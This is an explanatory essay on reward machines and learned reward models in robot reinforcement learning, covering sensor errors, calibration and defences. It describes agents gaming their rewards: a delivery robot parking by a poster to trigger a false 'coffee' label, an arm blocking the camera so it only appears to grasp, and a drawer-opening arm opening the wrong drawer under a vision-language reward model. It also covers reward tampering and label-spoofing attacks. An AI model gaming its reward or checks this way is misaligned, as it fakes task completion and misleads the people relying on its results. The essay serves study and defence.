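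Prob-IRM has the same problem as the mining robot. In one example, a robot stays beside a possible coffee machine for three readings, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, with no new information. The paper reports that this made little practical difference in its experiments, but the main tests used simulated random sensor errors, which are a mild case. Another test used trained classifiers as detectors, and a fixed classifier repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same input. In that test, both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine settled on worse policies. The classifiers for the office and decorations were also the least accurate, so the test doesn't show how much of the harm came from repeated mistakes.

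During training, Prob-IRM rewards the robot when the belief that the task is complete increases. In principle, a robot could earn reward by collecting misleading labels instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues avoid this by training on true rewards.

### Measures a designer can take

The designer can start by calibrating the detector, so that events it gives a probability of 0.8 occur 80% of the time. This requires recordings labeled with the events that really happened. Very low error rates take a long time to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 steps, the designer needs about 300,000 independent steps with no false alarms, which takes over eight hours at ten steps a second.

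Calibration doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Even if the mining robot's figure of 0.6 were perfectly calibrated, with 60% of cells of that appearance containing gold, repeated digs would raise the belief to 0.936.

Another safeguard is to change the machine state only after several detections in a row. The next table shows the chance of a false record within 1,000 steps when the detector gives false alarms on 0.1% of steps. In the last column, the false alarms come in bursts averaging ten steps, as they might when a shadow crosses the camera's view.

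| Rule | Independent errors | Errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 63% | 9.5% |
| Three detections in a row | About one in a million | 7.8% |

Bursts lower the first figure, because the same number of false alarms falls into fewer separate incidents. But they remove nearly all the benefit of waiting for three detections. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a microphone that detects breaking china, is more useful than taking repeated readings from one camera, though it helps only if the two sensors don't fail for the same reason.

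A rule that waits for repeated detections also misses more real events. If the detector catches a real event on 90% of the steps it lasts, it will detect a three-step event on all three steps only 73% of the time. Requiring only two detections out of three raises that to 97%, with at most a 0.3% chance of a false record in 1,000 steps if errors are independent. Neither rule can catch an event that appears in only one reading.

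The designer can also make the record correctable. In the delivery machine, a breakage label could lead to a "possible breakage" state, where the robot turns back and looks again. If the second look clears 95% of false alarms, the 63% chance of a false record falls to about 5%. But if it also wrongly clears 5% of real breakages, those go unrecorded. Poor lighting can cause the same mistake twice, so the second look should come from another angle or use another sensor. The robot also has to check that an intact vase is the original, since a caretaker may have replaced a broken one.

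Finally, the robot can act to gain information. In the colour task, the detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. After training, the car could drive closer to remove the doubt. Li and colleagues think this is why even the weaker tracking methods succeeded there.

A robot takes such steps only if its belief shows that they are worthwhile. Suppose the delivery robot has a 65% chance of holding coffee, the office is five steps away, and arriving without coffee ends the run. Weighing the tray takes one step, and picking up a missing cup takes another. At γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

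- leave at once: 0.65 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.43
- weigh the tray first: 0.65 × 0.9⁵ + 0.35 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.57

The robot should weigh the tray. But if two more readings of the same scene have raised its belief to 0.96, the calculation gives 0.63 for leaving and 0.59 for weighing. The robot leaves, although its real chance of having coffee is still 65%. Correlated errors can therefore make this measure fail too, by making the robot too confident to check.

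## When labels are spoofed

Every guarantee described so far applies to the trace of labels, not to the events they stand for. If a robot reverses into a vase its camera can't see, the trace still satisfies "G not decoration".

Let p be the share of runs whose labels satisfy the formula, and ε the share whose labels satisfy it although the real events don't. The robot actually completes the task in at least p − ε of its runs. With p at 99% and ε at 1%, that is at least 98%. But ε depends on what the robot does, so a value measured before training may not hold afterwards. Accidental sensor errors occur whatever the robot's goal, but training can make false labels far more common if they earn reward, and an outsider can add them on purpose.

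### When a false label earns the reward

Suppose a camera above the robot's tray decides whether "coffee" is true, and the robot earns 1 for reaching the office after that label. A poster on the corridor wall shows a cup. When the robot parks beside the poster, the printed cup appears to stand on the tray, and the detector reports "coffee" on 10% of steps. Going to the coffee machine and then to the office takes 12 steps. Going straight to the office takes 4 and passes the poster. At γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

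- fetch real coffee: 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31
- wait at the poster for a false label, then go to the office: 0.9³ × 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.35

The fraction 0.09/0.19 is the average discount for the wait. The best policy is to stand by the poster and arrive with an empty tray.

The designer would not notice the problem from the detector's accuracy early in training. If the robot spends one step in 100 beside the poster while it explores, the detector gives one false label per 1,000 steps. After training, every run contains a false label, so the log shows a delivery each time even though the robot delivers no coffee.

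With counterfactual experiences (CRM), a single false label can give the poster a high value, because the robot may already have learned to finish a delivery.

A simulated robot arm learned a similar trick when it was trained on human judgement instead of a programmed reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the network's output. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the robot was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

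Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That can work only if the evaluators can tell real success from apparent success. Without the white lines, more comparisons from the same camera angle would probably have reinforced the false grasp.

### Vision-language models as success detectors

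Vision-language models now do much of this judging. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned them to classify whether a task was complete, then used the yes-or-no answers in training, and more recently built models that score partial progress. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) tested open and proprietary models as sources of reward and found that none excelled across tasks. Training a real robot with rewards from their own model, RoboReward-8B, worked better than using Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people worked better than either.

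*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a robot arm learns from such a reward. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and Robometer, another published reward model, scored each run from eight camera frames and the instruction. The researchers then used the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received, to count the runs in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one. They also ran some of the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per row of the table.

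| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Success rose under both reward models, so a designer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem. Success also rose with the simulator's record, but wrong-drawer failures did not clearly change, which suggests that the reward was the cause. On the real arm, the gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's record was 14 points (95% interval about 4 to 25).

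Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score (0.64) than wrong-drawer failures (0.61). But the average over all the starting policy's runs was only 0.32, because most runs failed by achieving very little. Training shifts probability from low-scoring runs to high-scoring ones, which include wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard formula for the best policy when training penalises any departure from the starting policy. The new probability of each run is proportional to

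(old probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the run's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 1 and every run earns the average score for its outcome, which works out at about 0.18 for the runs that achieved little. Successes then rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

Robometer looked accurate because of the same mixture of failures. It ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

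None of these experiments used a reward machine, but the same models could supply a reward machine's labels. Robometer's published training recipe counts a run as successful once the model's estimate exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer runs, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of the failures where the arm opened the wrong drawer and in 73% of real successes. A reward machine that used this threshold to detect "middle drawer open" would advance more often when the arm opened the wrong drawer than when it opened the right one.

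### The theory of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward in each state from the reward the robot observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the robot observes the maximum reward.

A robot whose reward sensor can err provably can't learn the true reward from its observed rewards alone. For any world where the true reward is R, between 0 and 1, there is another possible world where the true reward is 1 − R and the sensor errs in a way that produces the same observations. A policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

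The delivery robot's records are ambiguous in the same way. They are consistent with a poster that fools the camera and with a hidden coffee dispenser that works one time in ten. Someone has to supply information from another source to determine which explanation is right.

It is not enough to guarantee the robot that some states, such as those in the laboratory, always give true rewards. The 2017 paper shows that a robot that reasons about possible corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, even when the number of false states is limited. Richer data about the rewards can sometimes solve the problem completely. Choosing at random among good options, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, can help when states with high true rewards greatly outnumber the false ones, so it would help little with one coffee machine and one poster.

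In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the reward machine's code, from tampering with its input. In their analysis, a robot has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the reward it observes. They draw causes and effects as a diagram, and the robot has no such incentive if no path of arrows leads from its actions through the event to the reward.

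The robot has to be able to make the "coffee" label true by fetching coffee, so a designer can't remove every way for it to do so. The aim is to remove the other ways, such as placing something in front of the camera.

Their definition of tampering excludes cases where the robot exploits a flawed reward without interfering with it. The hand in front of the camera interfered with the evaluators' view, so moving the camera could fix the false grasp. The reward model misjudged the wrong drawer even though it was in plain view, so moving the camera could not fix that error.

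### False labels from an outsider

After training, the robot's labels may come from a separate vision program or over a network. In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) considers an attacker who can alter the labels before they reach the reward machine but can't interfere with training. The work is a master's thesis and, to Nodari's knowledge, the first security analysis of reward machines.

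The tests used three small grid worlds. Cookie World is the task described earlier, with a button and a hidden cookie. In Keys World, the robot must find two keys and open two doors. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction in one room and then must collect the right symbol from another. Without interference, the robots succeeded in every test run.

Nodari then altered a random share of the label sets, either replacing them with false events or suppressing real ones. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

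| World | Type of change | 1% altered | 10% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | False events | 1.7% | 15.8% | 54.8% |
| Cookie | Suppressed events | 0.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Keys (one robot) | False events | 1.4% | 18.5% | 80.9% |
| Keys (one robot) | Suppressed events | 0.8% | 10.3% | 59.1% |
| Symbol | False events | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Symbol | Suppressed events | 0% | 0% | 0% |

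Suppressing events probably did less harm because the robot can often trigger them again, as with a missed coffee pickup. In Cookie World, it can press the button a second time. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because each false label set also replaces the true one.

Symbol World had the lowest failure rates but the most troubling failures. No robot failed by running out of time, and every failure under false events came from collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari attributes this to a false instruction that arrived before the robot had read the real one and moved the reward machine to the state for a different task. The robot then took about 22 steps to reach its goal, whether the goal was right or wrong. A delivery robot that failed in the same way would deliver on time to the wrong person.

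Nodari also tested attackers who chose which events to hide. Attackers who saw only the labels usually had to alter a very large share of them. In Cookie World, 70% to 80% of runs failed, but the attacker altered 74% to 89% of the labels, which a victim could easily notice. These shares are high partly because the attack succeeded. In Keys World, for example, the robot never left the hallway, so the same label kept recurring and the attacker hid it every time.

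The thesis's last results suggest that an attack can succeed with much less tampering. An attacker who also knew the machine's current state made 66% of Keys World runs fail while altering fewer than 1% of the labels. But this figure comes from a single robot, the only one of the ten Nodari trained without reward shaping that had learned the task well enough to test. Among ten robots trained with shaping, the same light attacks made only about 1% to 4% of runs fail.

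The evidence is too weak to treat shaping as a defence. One side of the comparison had only one robot, so the difference could be due to that robot's particular policy. Shaping also didn't help in Keys World when Nodari suppressed events at random. At the 50% level, the robots with shaping failed in 64% of runs, compared with 59% for the one without.

### Defences and their gaps

A second, independent sensor, such as a scale under the tray, would expose the poster, because a printed cup adds no weight. But if the reward requires both the camera and the scale, training will favour anything that triggers both, such as a stapler on the tray beside the poster. Two sensors that rarely fail together while the robot explores may therefore fail together in every run after training. If an outsider is spoofing the labels, a second sensor helps only if its labels travel by a separate route. Nodari didn't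 test this defence. The white lines in the grasping task improved the evaluators' view but didn't add a second sensor.

One defense against spoofed labels is to put the detector out of the robot's reach. *QT-Opt* (2018) describes a robot that learned to pick objects out of a bin. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the system took a picture of the bin. It took another after the arm had tried to drop the object back in. If the two pictures matched, the grasp had failed. Because the arm had moved out of view, it couldn't pass this test by hiding an object behind its hand.

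Of the 28 failures the test recorded for a policy with a 96% success rate, three were actually successes. The policy still performed very well, so this kind of detector is practical, but it was not compared with a camera that the arm could block. If the coffee machine reported each cup it dispensed, the delivery robot might learn to press the button and drive off without the cup.

A second automaton can reject impossible event orders by checking the labels against the building's layout. "Coffee" should occur only at the coffee machine, and if the office is five steps away, "office" can't occur two steps after "coffee". This check would catch the poster and many random false events, but it would miss a false instruction that arrived just as the robot entered the instruction room. It also can't detect a hidden event directly and can only flag that an expected label is overdue. If the robot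 stops whenever the check fails, an attacker can stop it by triggering a failure. Nodari's experiments don't include such a check, so how much it would help is still an open question.

**Using separate ground truth in training** is the defence with the best evidence, because the drawer experiment compared the two kinds of reward directly. Li and colleagues also trained their policies on true rewards. A robot trained this way would get no reward for standing by the poster.

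Outside a simulator, someone has to provide the ground truth for each episode, and one training run in the drawer experiment took 5,040 episodes. Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer labeled episodes. The designer runs the starting policy between 120 and 512 times, and a person or a simulator labels the outcomes. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with, training will probably make them more common.

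The researchers' predictions were correct in all nine studies, and they made seven of them before training. In a task of stacking a red cube on a block, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check can't detect a trick that the starting policy never performs, and the researchers acknowledge that training also creates new behaviour.

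They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each simulated run, software returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures ended at 16% in simulation and 11% on the real arm, compared with 25% and 24% under the ordinary Robometer reward. The repair needs a simulator, and it removes only the credit for moving the wrong object, so the poster, which never moves, would still fool the camera.

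A sound training reward doesn't stop an outsider from altering labels later.

**Audits of runs.** An audit can catch false labels from either source because it checks the physical result, not the labels. The designer picks runs at random and asks the recipients whether coffee arrived. If 24% of runs end at the wrong drawer, ten audited runs have a 94% chance of including at least one such run. A rarer fault takes many more audits to find.

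Auditors should record what happened in the failed runs as well as how many failed, because wrong-drawer failures rose along with the success rate in the drawer experiment. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the robot's own camera. The trials on the real Franka arm exposed the wrong-drawer failures, as an audit would, but neither they nor Nodari's experiments tested whether auditors can catch a deliberate attacker. Because an audit comes after the event, it can't prevent irreversible damage such as a broken vase, though a missing coffee can still be replaced.
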